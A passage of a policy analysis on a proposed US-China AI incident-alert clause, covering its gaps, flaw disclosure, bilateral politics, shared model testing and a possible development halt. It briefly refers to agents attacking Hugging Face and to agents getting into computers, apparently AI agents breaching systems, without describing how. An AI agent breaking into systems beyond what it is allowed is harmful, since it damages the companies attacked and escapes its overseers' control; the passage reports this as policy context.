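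This clause would also have missed the Hugging Face attack, because American agents attacked an American company. That gap matters, but a government that does not want to "open it up" is unlikely to report domestic failures to its main rival. The clause's final sentence preserves the main advantage of the if-then form, since an honest report does not put the sender in breach. The clause would not cover deliberate attacks, which Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes from accidents, and no government could be relied on to report its own attacks.

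Even with domestic reporting rules in place, this modest clause would face obstacles, because explaining how an agent got in may reveal an unrepaired software flaw. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could let the sender withhold technical details until the flaw is fixed, as long as it identified the affected computers at once.

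Politics may be a greater obstacle. Guo Shan, of the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. Guo said Chinese officials see infighting in Washington and "don't really know who they can talk to." Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations to worsen after the new Congress convenes in January.

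Shared testing is only partly feasible. The two countries could exchange testing methods, as Bessent expects, which would help because they cannot agree on a capability trigger until they measure the capability in the same way. Exchanging test results would be harder, and letting the other side test a model harder still, because both could expose military secrets. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but their countries are allies.

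A halt is not achievable for now. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," and China has not publicly offered to stop either. American politics could change this. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and one Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, has called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But she does not speak for her party, and Trump remains president. A serious incident might change more minds. Scholefield and colleagues accept that governments may act only after concrete harm, so they want incident reporting in place before then.

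The parties could use the alert clause to prepare for a halt without requiring one. The clause already requires the sender to state whether the system is still running. The parties could add that a government whose developer stops a system after an incident must announce the stop and give 48 hours' notice before work resumes. Unlike in the company halts of 2026, each government would then at least know when the other side had stopped and when it was about to start again.
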